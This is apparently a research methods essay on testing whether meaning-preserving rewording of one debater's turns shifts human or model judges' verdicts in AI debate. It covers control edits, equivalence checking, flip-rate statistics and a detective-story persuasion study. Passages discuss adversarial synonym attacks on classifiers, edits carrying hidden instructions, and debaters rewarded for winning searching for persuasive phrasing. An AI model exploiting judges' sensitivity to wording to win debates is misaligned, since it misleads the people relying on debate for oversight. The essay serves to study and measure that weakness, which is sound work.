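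Language models often make this error. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, describe a radiology report that gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding. A small model's paraphrase stated the disease as the cause. Across five models that paraphrased single sentences, the expressed certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of scientific findings and in 24% to 38% of radiology sentences. These rates are rough, because another model scored the paraphrases and people who made the same comparisons agreed only weakly with one another.

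The direction of the errors matters more than their exact rate. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Evenly split errors would partly cancel in the net shift, but a tendency to raise certainty makes the edited speaker's case stronger on average, which would look just like an advantage from phrasing. Errors in the other direction also occur. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports style rewrites that turned "30%" into "roughly 30%" and notes that a rule-based filter cannot catch every such change.

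### Whose turns to edit

The two transcripts in a pair should differ in only one speaker's words. If the experimenter rewords both speakers in the same way, any advantage from the phrasing can cancel out, so a net shift of zero wouldn't show that the phrasing has no effect. She should pick the speaker to edit at random, with half the edited speakers arguing for the right answer, so that she can see whether a phrasing helps a wrong answer as much as a right one. If the budget allows, she can make two edited versions of each original, one with speaker A's turns reworded and one with speaker B's.

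Rewording more sentences makes an effect easier to detect, but it also makes an unintended change more likely. If a model altered the certainty of 25% of the sentences it reworded, near the low end of Belem's range, and its errors were independent, rewording a ten-sentence turn would introduce at least one such error 94% of the time. Editing one or two sentences is safer, provided they contain part of the argument.

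Edits to a transcript should leave quotations unchanged. In Khan and colleagues' debates, software compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marked exact matches as verified. The judges had instructions to trust only verified quotations, and 81% of those surveyed said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding. Changing one word inside a quotation either removes the verified mark or leaves it on words that are not in the story.

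The opponent's later turns also limit what the experimenter can change. If she replies, "My opponent says only that the solvent 'probably' reached the lake," the word "probably" has to stay in the original turn unless the reply is edited to match. Editing the reply would break the rule of editing only one speaker, so it is better to change a sentence that nobody quotes.

Speaker order may also affect verdicts. Khan and colleagues randomized the position of the answers and found little position bias in human judges of debates, but a lot in model judges. Even a small bias can distort the results if order is correlated with the edit, for example if the edited speaker always comes first. Both versions in a pair should therefore keep the same order, and the edited speaker should come first in half of the pairs.

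How to balance the order of the speakers depends on whether they write simultaneously or take turns. In Khan's format, both debaters write each round at the same time, so the experimenter can swap their positions within a round and the replies still make sense. When speakers take turns, a swap would put a reply before the statement it answers, so the experimenter can instead edit the first speaker's text in half of the debates and the second speaker's in the other half.

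### Producing and freezing the edit

A person can write the paraphrases, or a model can draft them for a person to correct. Either can start from the content rules in *Style over Substance?*, which require keeping every claim, number and citation, copying technical terms exactly, adding nothing, and staying close to the original length. For debates, the experimenter should also require that hedges and quantity words such as "some" and "most" stay equally strong. Such instructions help only partly, since Belem and colleagues found that prompting reduced changes in certainty but did not eliminate them.

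The writer who rewords a passage should see as little else as possible. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) gave their rewriting model only the passage, without the surrounding text or the right answer. A writer who does not know which answer is right cannot favor it, even by accident. But a writer who sees only the passage cannot tell whether a phrase like "that reading" still refers to the right thing, so someone else must read the edited passage in the full transcript.

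Each paraphrase should come directly from the original. When Belem and colleagues had a Claude 4.5 model paraphrase medical sentences repeatedly, certainty had risen in 20% of the examples after one pass and in 40% after five. An experimenter who dislikes a draft should discard it and start again from the source text.

She then compares the two files by computer, including line breaks and bold type, to confirm that only the intended words differ, and stores them with the instructions, the model version and any random seed. She should keep rejected drafts in the same record, with the reason for each rejection. She should freeze the files before the equivalence check, so that the check covers exactly the text judges will read. If a pair fails, she can drop it or write a new edit and check that, but repairing the pair without rechecking it would put untested wording into the main study.

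### Control edits

Including an exact copy of each version lets researchers measure the retest flip rate. The copies are also useful when each judge reads only once. If two randomly chosen groups read identical files, their verdicts should differ only by chance, so a large gap suggests a fault in how judges were assigned or how the text was displayed.

A positive control changes the meaning on purpose. In the lake debate, the experimenter could have the biologist measure the oxygen before the fish died instead of after, and adjust any reply that depends on the timing. This removes the main objection to the oxygen reading, so more judges should blame the bloom. If the verdicts don't change, the judges may have read carelessly, the debate may be too lopsided, or the study may be too small. A null result for the paraphrase would then be weak evidence that wording doesn't matter.

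The positive control should be about as conspicuous as the paraphrase. Reversing every claim in a turn would show only that judges are paying attention. The rejected paraphrase that dropped "probably" is a good second positive control because it tests whether the study can detect a meaningful one-word change.

Another control is to paraphrase a passage that has no bearing on the question, such as a remark about the lake's popularity with anglers. This paraphrase should be as long as the main edit and come from the same writer. If it moves verdicts as much as the main edit does, the phrasing of the argument is probably not the cause. The cause might be judges' ordinary inconsistency or a general reaction to the writer's style.

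Xu and Gao used a control of this type with model judges. Each judge read a 30-step log of an AI agent playing a text game and had to find the step with a planted error. The researchers made two versions of each of 285 logs, one with the agent's reasoning paraphrased at the faulty step and a control with it paraphrased at the step just before.

| Model judge | Correct on original | Correct, faulty step reworded | Correct, earlier step reworded | Answers changed, faulty step reworded | Answers changed, earlier step reworded |
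|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.1% | 62.5% | 59.3% | 44 of 285 | 37 of 285 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.6% | 58.9% | 58.2% | 46 of 285 | 46 of 285 |

Rewording the faulty step changed about 15% of GPT-4.1's answers, and rewording a different passage as a control changed 13%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the two counts were equal. The wording of the faulty step therefore had no detectable special influence. These results don't show whether rewording any passage changes the models' answers or whether some answers would have changed on a second run of the same log. Testing an exact copy would separate those explanations, so a study needs both an exact copy and a reworded control.

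An edit's effect can also depend heavily on its location. In another experiment, Xu and Gao trained a small model on logs in which the agent's reasoning always stopped at the error. Adding one bland sentence to every step after the error lowered the model's accuracy by 59 points, while adding it to every step before the error did no harm. The model had learned to use the point where the reasoning ended as a cue, and the sentences added after the error hid it.

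### Typical edits and worst-case edits

If researchers generate many paraphrases and show human judges only those that changed a cheap model judge's verdict, the resulting flip rate no longer describes ordinary rewording. This screening does avoid spending money on edits that are unlikely to change a verdict.

Suppose 10 of 100 paraphrases would each shift human verdicts by 20 points and the other 90 would have no effect. The average shift is 2 points. A model judge flags 8 of the 10 effective paraphrases and, because it is inconsistent, 9 of the 90 ineffective ones. The 17 flagged paraphrases have an average shift of 9.4 points, almost five times the average for all 100.

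Real screening could be less successful, because models and people react to different things. Gourabathina and colleagues compared four language models with 36 medical students who made treatment decisions from written cases. Changes to gender and style affected the models' decisions more, while turning a case into a dialogue or a summary affected the students' decisions more. Some of the students' reaction may have been justified, since a summary can leave out clinical details. Khan and colleagues found a similar mismatch in debate, where two debaters that model judges had rated very differently produced very similar results with human judges. Selecting edits by their effect on a model may therefore miss the phrasings that sway people most.

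To study typical edits, the experimenter first defines a population of edits, such as single-sentence paraphrases written by a particular model under given instructions. She then draws edits at random and keeps every one that passes the equivalence check, even if it seems uninteresting. She can then estimate how much this kind of rewording shifts verdicts on average in debates like those sampled.

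A worst-case study searches for the most effective edit that preserves the meaning. The experimenter should report how many edits she tried and measure the best one's effect again on new judges, because the best of many noisy results usually overstates the real effect. The new measurement can support the claim that a debater could gain at least this much through phrasing in these debates, but it doesn't show how often such phrasings occur. If the search finds no effective edit, one may still exist.

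Whether to test typical or worst-case edits depends on how the verdicts will be used. When researchers use debate to measure accuracy and nobody has selected the wording for its effect, typical edits are the better guide to how much the score depends on phrasing. When verdicts serve as rewards, the debater also searches for wording that wins, so worst-case edits are more relevant. Khan and colleagues did a mild version of this search without any training. They had a model write 16 drafts of each argument and kept the one that a model judge found most persuasive. Those drafts differed in content as well as wording. A worst-case rewording study would hold the content fixed and search over phrasing alone, preferably with one group of people choosing among the candidates and another group judging the winner.

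## Checking that the edit left the meaning unchanged

A faulty edit can give judges a good reason to change their verdicts, as the dropped "probably" in the lake debate showed. In the data, such a change looks the same as one made only because the judge liked the new phrasing. The experimenter therefore has to check whether each edit changed the meaning before the main study starts, and without using verdicts.

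### What has to stay the same

Two versions of a transcript are equivalent if a careful reader could learn the same things relevant to the question from either. Stating the same facts is not enough, as these invented sentences from the lake debate show.

| What must match | Original | Edit that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | "The drain may have carried solvent." | "The drain seems to have carried solvent." |
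| Emphasis | "The leak was small, but it was upstream." | "The leak was upstream, but it was small." |
| Attribution | "The factory says the tank lost 400 litres." | "The tank lost 400 litres." |
| Implied strength of evidence | "Two of the three samples contained solvent." | "Samples contained solvent." |

Both sentences about the leak state the same two facts, but each uses "but" to mark its second fact as more important. A difference that is irrelevant to the question, such as a slightly warmer tone, is acceptable.

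In its review of work on scientific writing, *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) distinguishes how strongly a speaker asserts a claim from how well the evidence supports it. Replacing "suggests" with "proves" strengthens only the assertion, and dropping "two of the three" changes only the evidence, so a check should cover both.

The experimenter also has to write down this standard with examples, because "paraphrase" has no fixed meaning. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) tested paraphrase-detection models on ten datasets and found trade-offs that no single dataset would have shown.

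### When the choice of wording carries information

Some pairs of wordings are logically equivalent but still seem to convey different information. Psychologists have argued about these framing effects for decades. In the best-known example, by Tversky and Kahneman, participants choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. A second group reads the same choice in terms of deaths, so that 400 people die under the first programme. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% of participants chose the certain programme, compared with 22% when they were described as deaths.

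*Framing Effects*, an overview by the psychologists Sher and McKenzie, describes the usual conclusion that two framings of a choice are equivalent, so people who choose differently depending on the framing are being incoherent. If so, an experimenter could swap one framing for the other and count every resulting change in verdict as an effect of wording.

Mandel (2014) argued that "200 saved" and "400 die" are not equivalent descriptions, because many people read "200 saved" as "at least 200 saved". On that reading, the sure programme might save more than 200 people, while "400 die" suggests that it might lose more than 400. It is then reasonable to prefer the programme in the first version and avoid it in the second. In one of his experiments, 64% of participants said they read the number as a minimum and 30% as an exact figure, and the framing effect appeared only among the first group.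 Participants gave their readings after they had chosen, so some may have picked the reading that justified their choice. But in another experiment Mandel put "at least" or "exactly" into the text, and the effect again depended on which wording he used.

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, replicated the study and concluded that the effect persists when the wording is precise. The two sets of results conflict, so ambiguity may explain some of the effect but probably not all of it. Anyone building paired transcripts can avoid the dispute by stating both numbers (200 live and 400 die) in both versions.

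A second objection applies even when the numbers are exact. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that two frames are equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of ground beef. Calling it "75% lean" may imply that beef is usually less lean, while calling it "25% fat" may imply that beef is usually less fatty. A shopper who prefers the beef described as lean could be acting sensibly on that hint.

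The older explanation is that "lean" has more pleasant associations, or leads people to think of favorable evidence first. If that drives the preference, the preference is still a bias, even if the hint is real. Both processes could operate at once.

A speaker's choice of frame is probably less informative in a debate than in a butcher's shop. It is informative only if the speaker would have chosen the other frame had the facts been different. A debater rewarded for winning will say that the tank "kept 90% of its solvent" whenever that sounds better than "lost 10%", so a judge who knows this can infer little from the phrase. Some judges will still infer something from it, and whether they are mistaken depends on what they believe about the speaker. It is safer to test frame switches as a separate condition, with its own results, than to include them in the main set of edits.

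The check can also be too strict. After a study finds an effect, a critic can nearly always think of some hint in the new wording. If every such suggestion counted, almost no result could show that judges respond to wording alone. A difference in meaning should count only if someone identified it before seeing the verdicts.

### How often supposedly harmless edits fail

The longest record of failures comes from adversarial attacks on language models. In a typical attack, a program replaces words in a text with supposed synonyms until a model misclassifies it. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced one such attack, TextFooler. Pairs of human raters labeled its altered sentences as similar to the originals, dissimilar or ambiguous. Morris, Lifland and colleagues objected to asking raters about similarity in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), because two sentences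 can look similar by sharing most of their words and still mean different things.

Morris and colleagues asked raters whether edits made by the attack program TextFooler and by another attack preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed 4 as the minimum for a sound edit. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the other attack's averaged 2.70. One edit to a film review had changed "riveting" to "baffling". When the researchers tightened TextFooler's filters to match human judgement, its success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Some of the lost edits may have preserved the meaning, because stricter filters also leave the program fewer edits to try, but much of the models' apparent fragility had depended on poor edits.

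Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced part of the problem to words with several senses. In the 26,600 swaps they examined, made by an attack that takes synonyms from a dictionary database, only 20% of the new words matched the sense of the original word in its context, and 75% matched a different sense of the original word. Such an attack could replace "recommend" with "urge" in "I highly recommend it".

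Modern language models make fewer crude errors of this kind, but it is hard to stop them from changing how certain a claim sounds. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the level of certainty, the share of paraphrased scientific findings with altered certainty fell only from 50.6% to 40.1%. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, so the changes distort an average less than they can distort a single pair. Models can also change a writer's position. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that edits by three different models all moved human essays in the same direction, and that essays written with heavy use of AI were more likely to take a neutral position.

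Other recent checks are more reassuring. *Brittlebench* used a model to judge 2,400 altered questions, and human annotators agreed with the model in 94% of the cases compared. The vast majority of the questions kept the information needed to answer them, and the failures occurred in only two benchmarks and two kinds of edit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), a model compared paraphrased chains of reasoning with the originals, 100 for each subject, and judged 98% equivalent in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic.

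Much of the gap between 40% and 2% probably comes from what the checkers asked. A mathematics problem has the same answer whether its author sounds confident or hesitant, so both versions will pass a check for whether the crucial information survived. Debaters argue about how far uncertain evidence supports a conclusion, so Belem's stricter question about certainty is more relevant to their transcripts, and it is safer to plan for the higher failure rates.

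Whether an edit keeps the meaning can also depend on the kind of edit. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) had a model judge whether the edit kept the meaning in 313 pairs of texts. The model passed all the formatting changes and 74% of the changes to individual words.

Some studies of rewording omit this check. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typos, informal spelling and other noise to 3,822 texts and counted how often four model judges changed their decision about which of two people, if either, a text supported. With typos in roughly a third of the words, the share of changed decisions ranged from 1.2% to 10.7%, depending on the judge. The researchers designed their rules for adding noise to preserve the content, but they state that they ran no human study to confirm that it did.

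Rules alone are not enough to ensure that an edit preserves meaning. One of their rules for the informal condition adds fillers to the ends of sentences, and one of the fillers is "idk" ("I don't know"), which a reader could take as a hedge. "Idk" probably did not drive the results, because flip rates were similar in a variant that used particles such as "lah" instead of the fillers, and because the judges mostly moved away from neutral decisions. Still, people checking the edits would have noticed the problem before the experiment.

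### Why verdicts cannot serve as the test

The judges' verdicts cannot be used to check whether an edit preserved the meaning, because the experiment tests whether those verdicts change when the meaning does not. If every edit that changed a verdict were counted as changing the meaning, the experiment could never find a meaning-preserving edit that changed a verdict. A similar rule is defensible in studies of attacks on models, where people provide a reference independent of the model being tested. For example, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) counted an altered review as valid if people still gave it the original label, positive or negative.

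Suppose a new phrasing preserves the meaning in all of 100 debates, shifts verdicts toward its speaker by 30 points in ten of them, and has no effect in the rest. The net shift is 3 points. An experimenter who assumes that large changes in verdicts must come from faulty edits will discard those ten debates and wrongly report a net shift of zero.

An unchanged verdict does not prove that an edit preserved the meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people about reviews altered by nine attacks. For one attack, participants correctly labeled 86.8% of the altered reviews as positive or negative, close to the 88.8% for the originals. Yet when they saw both versions side by side, they rated how well that attack preserved the meaning at only 2.09 on a scale where 1 is "no" and 4 is "yes". Similarly, an edit could remove an important hedge from a lopsided debate without changing any judge's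 verdict.

Dyrmishi's overall result also needs a baseline. Participants mislabelled 28% of altered reviews, and the researchers count all of these as cases where the attack changed people's understanding. But participants also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the edits account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

A related mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as evidence of sameness. A small study will often find no significant difference because it has too few labels to detect one. For four of the nine attacks, the proportion of correct labels did not differ significantly from that of the originals. One of the four had 84.2% correct, based on roughly 210 labels if the texts were evenly divided among the attacks. Those data are compatible with no drop or with a drop of up to nearly 10 points.

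To show that the two versions are equivalent, the experimenter decides in advance the largest difference she will tolerate, then checks that the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. Suppose raters compare the versions on a scale from −2 (the original gives much stronger evidence) to +2 (the edited version does), and she will tolerate an average difference of 0.2 in either direction. If the average is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.1, the 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.25. The difference is not statistically significant, but the interval extends past the margin, so she cannot claim equivalence. With four times as many independent ratings and the same average, the interval would shrink to about −0.05 to 0.15, which is within the margin, so she could claim equivalence.

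Even if the edits are balanced on average, individual edits can still change the meaning. One paraphrase that strengthens its speaker's case and another that weakens it can average to zero, and both will still cause flips. The experimenter therefore also needs to check individual pairs of original and edited versions.

### A procedure for checking pairs

A study with a few dozen pairs should check every one. A study that draws on thousands of generated edits can check a random sample if the main study uses edits from the same pool.

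The experimenter first uses software to check that the original and edited texts entail each other. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The check runs in both directions because the original can still entail an edited version that has lost information. For example, "Solvent reached the lake" entails "Solvent probably reached the lake", but not the reverse. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) shows a simple way to do this with a general language model, which receives the two texts and answers "True" if the first entails the second. The experimenter then swaps the texts and asks again.

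The experimenter should run the check on the edited sentences with a little context, not on whole transcripts. Two transcripts that differ in one sentence are almost identical, and software that scores overall similarity handles such pairs badly. Chiang and Lee found that one popular program gave sentences nearly the same similarity score whether words were replaced with synonyms or antonyms.

Entailment scores have a different weakness. They can be low for two answers that give the same fact, because extra detail in one answer blocks entailment in one direction. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired short correct answers with long ones, such as "Charles Darwin" with a sentence that also gives the date of his book. The average two-way score across 1,000 pairs was only 0.291 out of 1. Such low scores are errors when the goal is to decide whether two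 answers give the same fact, as it was in that paper. In a debate, though, the added date might be relevant evidence, so a low score is a useful sign that someone should read the pair.

Software can flag or reject an edit, but a person should decide whether to accept it, because high scores are less trustworthy than low ones. *SPARTA* (2025) labelled 310 paraphrase pairs by hand to test a model that rated them on a scale up to 5, and found most of the model's errors among the pairs it had given a 5. Tran's model judge passed a pair in which "What is the capital of France" became a question beginning "Why did the capital of France".

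The next check uses raters who will not serve as judges. Comparing the two versions closely would make them unsuitable as judges, because they would know both texts and pay unusual attention to wording. Raters need to know the question and see the surrounding transcript to tell which differences are relevant. They should not know which version is the original, which answer is right or what any judge decided. At least one rater needs to know the subject well enough to notice when a technical term has changed.

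Each rater sees the two passages as "Text A" and "Text B" in random order and works through three tasks:

1. List every difference that could matter to someone deciding the question.
2. Say which text sounds more certain, or that there is no clear difference.
3. Say which text gives stronger evidence for the speaker's answer, or that there is no clear difference.

The list comes first so that raters look for differences before they give an overall opinion. It also gives the experimenter a dated record, which she will need if critics later suggest that a difference in meaning explains her results. A single yes-or-no question is quicker and can work for short texts. For *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), five annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of reworded questions that had already passed automatic filters, and agreement that the two questions asked exactly the same thing exceeded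 92%. A debate needs the list as well, because an edit can change an argument's emphasis even when the argument still supports the same verdict.

Raters should compare the versions directly instead of scoring each one alone. Belem and colleagues tested models that scored the certainty of single texts and found that nearly everything received a high score, which hid the differences. They then recruited 138 people to compare 240 pairs, using the random order and neutral labels described above. The raters agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One rater's opinion of a subtle change in certainty is therefore weak evidence, so each pair needs several raters.

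Adding raters also produces more false alarms. If each of five raters independently objects to 10% of sound pairs, at least one rater will object to 41% of them. Rejecting all of these would waste effort and leave mostly minor edits that are unlikely to affect any judge. It is better to have another person, who has not seen any verdicts, decide whether each listed difference is real and relevant. Including some pairs in which the two versions are identical shows how often raters report differences that do not exist.

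If raters find no problems, that is informative only if they would have noticed them. The experimenter should therefore mix in pairs throughout whose meaning she has deliberately changed, and count how many the raters catch. These changes should be as subtle as the accidental ones she is worried about, such as "some" becoming "most", a missing "the factory says" or a misplaced "only". Obvious reversals would overstate the raters' ability to catch subtle changes. Tran's test included a set of edits that changed the content, some by inserting hidden instructions, and the model judge still rated 15% of them as the same on average. It would presumably miss a larger share of dropped hedges.

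The catch rate should describe the whole procedure, including software, raters and the final decision. Three raters who each catch half of the edits that change the meaning would together catch 87.5% of them if their misses were independent. But raters tend to miss the same subtle edits, so the real figure will be lower.

### How much undetected failures could add

Suppose the raters examine 100 randomly chosen pairs and find no failures. If a share *r* of the pool is faulty, the chance of drawing 100 sound pairs is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

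*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

If more than about 3% of the pool were faulty, there would be less than a one-in-twenty chance of finding no faulty pairs in a sample of about 100. Finding none therefore puts the 95% upper limit on the fault rate at about 3%. For other sample sizes with no faulty pairs, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a model judge examined 46 paraphrased descriptions of software settings and found no shift in intent, which still allows a failure rate of up to about 6%.

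The upper limit leads to a bound on how many flips the faulty pairs could cause. If judges flip on 25% of retests, a faulty pair can raise the flip rate by at most 75 points, from 25% to 100%. Faulty pairs could then add at most

0.03 × 0.75 = 0.0225,

or 2.25 percentage points, to the study's excess flip rate. This assumes that the faulty pairs have the same retest flip rate as the others. If they happened to be pairs on which nobody flips at retest, the limit would be 3 points.

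The limit is lower if a judge's two readings are independent. Write *p* and *q* for her choice probabilities on the two versions and *R* for her average retest flip rate, *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). Her excess flip rate is (*p* − *q*)², and

1 − 2*R* − (*p* − *q*)² = (1 − *p* − *q*)²,

which is never negative. The excess therefore cannot exceed 1 − 2*R*. With *R* at 25% that is 50 points, so the faulty pairs could add at most 1.5 points overall. The figure of 2.25 is safer because judges may remember their first verdict.

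Even 2.25 points is large for an excess flip rate. A rewording that shifted every judge's choice probability by 15 points would produce the same excess, since 0.15² = 0.0225. A clean sample of 100 pairs therefore cannot rule out faulty edits as the explanation for an excess of 2 points. Faulty edits distort the net shift less, relative to its size. If the edited speaker wins half of the verdicts on the original transcripts, a faulty pair can raise that speaker's share by at most 50 points. If 3% of pairs were faulty, they could add at most 1.5 points to the net shift, which would be 15 points in the same example.

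These calculations assume that the raters catch every failure. If they miss half, a clean sample is compatible with twice as many faulty pairs, about 6%, and the amount these pairs could add to the excess flip rate doubles to 4.5 points. The catch rate is also an estimate, based on a limited number of seeded pairs. The table shows the results for 20 seeded pairs, first using the observed catch rate and then its 95% lower limit.

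| Seeded pairs caught | Faulty pairs, at most | Added flips, at most | Faulty pairs, using the lower limit | Added flips, using the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 3% | 2.25 points | 3.5% | 2.6 points |
| 15 of 20 | 4% | 3 points | 5.5% | 4.1 points |
| 10 of 20 | 6% | 4.5 points | 10% | 7.5 points |

The last two columns combine two 95% limits, so their overall confidence is at least 90%, not 95%.

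Checking every pair and discarding the failures does not remove the need for a good catch rate. If a share *r* of the drafts is faulty and the raters catch a share *c* of those, the faulty share of what remains is

*r*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *rc*),

assuming they keep every sound pair. With 40% faulty drafts, close to Belem's figure for models told to preserve certainty, raters who catch half would leave a set in which 25% of the pairs are faulty. Raters who catch 95% would leave about 3%.

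These limits describe the worst case, in which a faulty pair flips every judge. A dropped hedge will usually flip far fewer, and the positive control that removes "probably" can be used to estimate its effect. If that control raises the excess flip rate by 10 points, dropped hedges in 3% of the pool's pairs would add only about 0.3 points. An edit that dropped a "not" could come much closer to the limit.

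## Should each judge see one version or both?

An experimenter with a checked set of paired transcripts can assign them to judges in three ways. Different judges can read the two versions of a case. Each judge can read the originals of some cases and the reworded versions of others, without reading any case twice. Or each judge can read both versions of the same case. All three designs can measure the net shift, but only the third can show whether an individual judge flips her verdict, because she reads the same case twice.

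### Different judges for each version

In a between-subject design, each judge reads one randomly assigned version of a case. Apart from chance differences, the two groups differ only in the wording they saw, so the difference in the share of judges reaching a given verdict estimates the net shift caused by the wording. Because judges see only one version, they can't compare wordings or recall an earlier verdict on the same case.

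Showing each judge only one version is expensive because each judge must read the instructions, pass a comprehension check and work through a practice debate to give a single verdict. The estimate is also noisy because the two groups contain different people with different leanings.

When each judge sees only one version, the main threat is losing judges unevenly after assignment. Suppose 10% of judges give up on a long reworded version and only 4% give up on the original. If the impatient judges are the ones who leave, the remaining groups will differ in patience as well as in the wording they read. Exclusion rules can cause the same problem. For example, a rule that drops everyone who read too fast may remove different sorts of people from the group with the longer text. Experimenters should report dropouts and exclusions separately for each version, and screen judges as much as possible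 before they see a transcript.

### What separate groups leave unknown

Suppose 60% of one group choose A on the original and 52% of another group choose A on the reworded version. The net shift is 8 points away from A. Let *x* be the percentage of all judges who would choose A both times if everyone read both versions. Then 60 − *x* percent would move from A to B and 52 − *x* percent from B to A, so the flip rate would be 112 − 2*x* percent.

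The percentage who choose A on both versions, *x*, can be at most 52, because only 52% choose A on the reworded version. It must be at least 12, because groups of 60% and 52% of the same people must overlap by at least 12%. The flip rate could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 88%.

| | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|
| A on both versions | 52% | 12% |
| A on the original, B on the reworded version | 8% | 48% |
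| B on the original, A on the reworded version | 0% | 40% |
| B on both versions | 40% | 0% |
| Flip rate | 8% | 88% |

Recruiting more judges would estimate the 60% and the 52% more precisely but would not narrow this range. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of judges who choose A on the two versions, the flip rate lies between the absolute difference between *P* and *Q* and the smaller of *P* + *Q* and 2 − *P* − *Q*. The range is narrow only for lopsided debates. With shares of 97% and 95%, for example, it runs from 2% to 8%.

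The excess flip rate is even less certain. If every judge's choice probability moved by the same 8 percentage points, the excess would be 0.08², or 0.64 points. If the judges were perfectly consistent on retest and moved as in the right-hand column of the table, it would be 88 points.

*The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) uses one of List's earlier field experiments to illustrate the problem. In it, men and women posing as ordinary customers bargained with the same sports-card dealers. When List counted only the first customer each of six dealers met, the average offer to women was $1.67 higher than the average offer to men. When he used both offers from every dealer, the average gap was $10, and he could also see how much each dealer contributed to it. Three dealers asked the woman for $20 or $25 more, two treated both customers alike, and one asked the woman for $5 less.

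### What many judges per version can recover

A study with separate groups can still detect some opposing shifts if many judges read each version of each transcript. For one transcript, let *D* be the difference between *P* and *Q*. The excess flip rate on that transcript equals *D*² plus the variance of the individual judges' shifts, by the same identity that holds for a whole study. Variance is never negative, so *D*² is a lower bound on the transcript's excess flip rate, and the average of *D*² over all transcripts is a lower bound on the study's.

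Suppose a phrase moves verdicts 20 points toward its speaker in half of the debates and 20 points away in the other half. The net shift is zero, but *D*² is 0.04 in every debate, so the excess flip rate must be at least 4 points. The method fails if judges of the same debate move in opposite directions. If half the judges of every debate move 20 points toward the speaker and the other half move 20 points away, every *D* is zero, so the bound is zero too, although the true excess is still 4 points.

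Sampling noise inflates the bound, because a chance difference between two groups becomes positive once squared. Write *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the observed shares and *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the numbers of judges, each giving one verdict. An unbiased estimate of *D*² is

(*s*₁ − *s*₂)² − *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/(*n*₁ − 1) − *s*₂(1 − *s*₂)/(*n*₂ − 1).

With shares of 60% and 52% and 100 judges per version, subtracting the expected noise from the squared shift gives 0.0064 − 0.0024 − 0.0025 = 0.0015. Noise alone would be expected to produce about three quarters of the raw squared shift. With ten judges per version and evenly split verdicts, noise would add 0.05 to the squared shift on average, even if the rewording did nothing. An experimenter who skipped the correction and took the square root would conclude that verdicts typically shifted by 22 percentage points.

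The estimate will be negative for some transcripts. The experimenter has to keep those values when she averages, since replacing them with zeros would bring back part of the noise. She can estimate the average's margin of error by resampling the transcripts.

The experimenter can sometimes raise the bound by grouping judges by a trait she recorded before they read anything. If a phrase makes judges with medical training more favorable and everyone else less favorable, the shifts cancel when the groups are combined, but not when she squares each group's shift separately.

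### The detective-story experiment

The human debate study that comes closest to a rewording experiment used separate groups of judges. Liu and colleagues used four detective stories with known solutions. For each story, one language model argued that the real culprit was guilty, and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had found suspicious. The models took turns giving an opening, an argument and a rebuttal, and a judge who had not read the story decided who did it.

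The researchers then gave one side a persuasive device. They used four kinds:

- Anchoring changed where in the argument earlier information appeared, to exploit people's attachment to what they hear first.
- Verbosity made the argument longer.
- Fallacies added flawed reasoning, such as a false dilemma.
- Jargon added technical or legal-sounding language.

Each story had one debate without a device and two variants of every device on each side, for 17 debates per story and 68 in total. A model rewrote the argument and rebuttal of the side with the device and left the openings and all of the opponent's turns unchanged.

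Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and paid a bonus for naming the real culprit. They excluded 31 who failed a question about the story or read faster than 400 words a minute. Each of the remaining 369 judged one debate.

Across all devices, verdicts moved toward the side that had one by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker won 67% of debates when it had the device and 50% when its opponent had it, and the 8.6 points are half of that 17-point gap. Different judges saw the two arrangements, so the flip rate between arrangements could be anything from 17% to 83%.

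| Device | Shift toward the side with the device | 95% interval | *p*-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |

No single device had a statistically significant effect, even before correcting for the four tests. This is weak evidence against any of the devices, because each was used in only about a quarter of the manipulated debates and the four estimates are so similar (a test for differences between them gave *p* = 0.956). The study supports the claim that this set of devices works on average, but not that jargon in particular works or that verbosity works better than fallacies.

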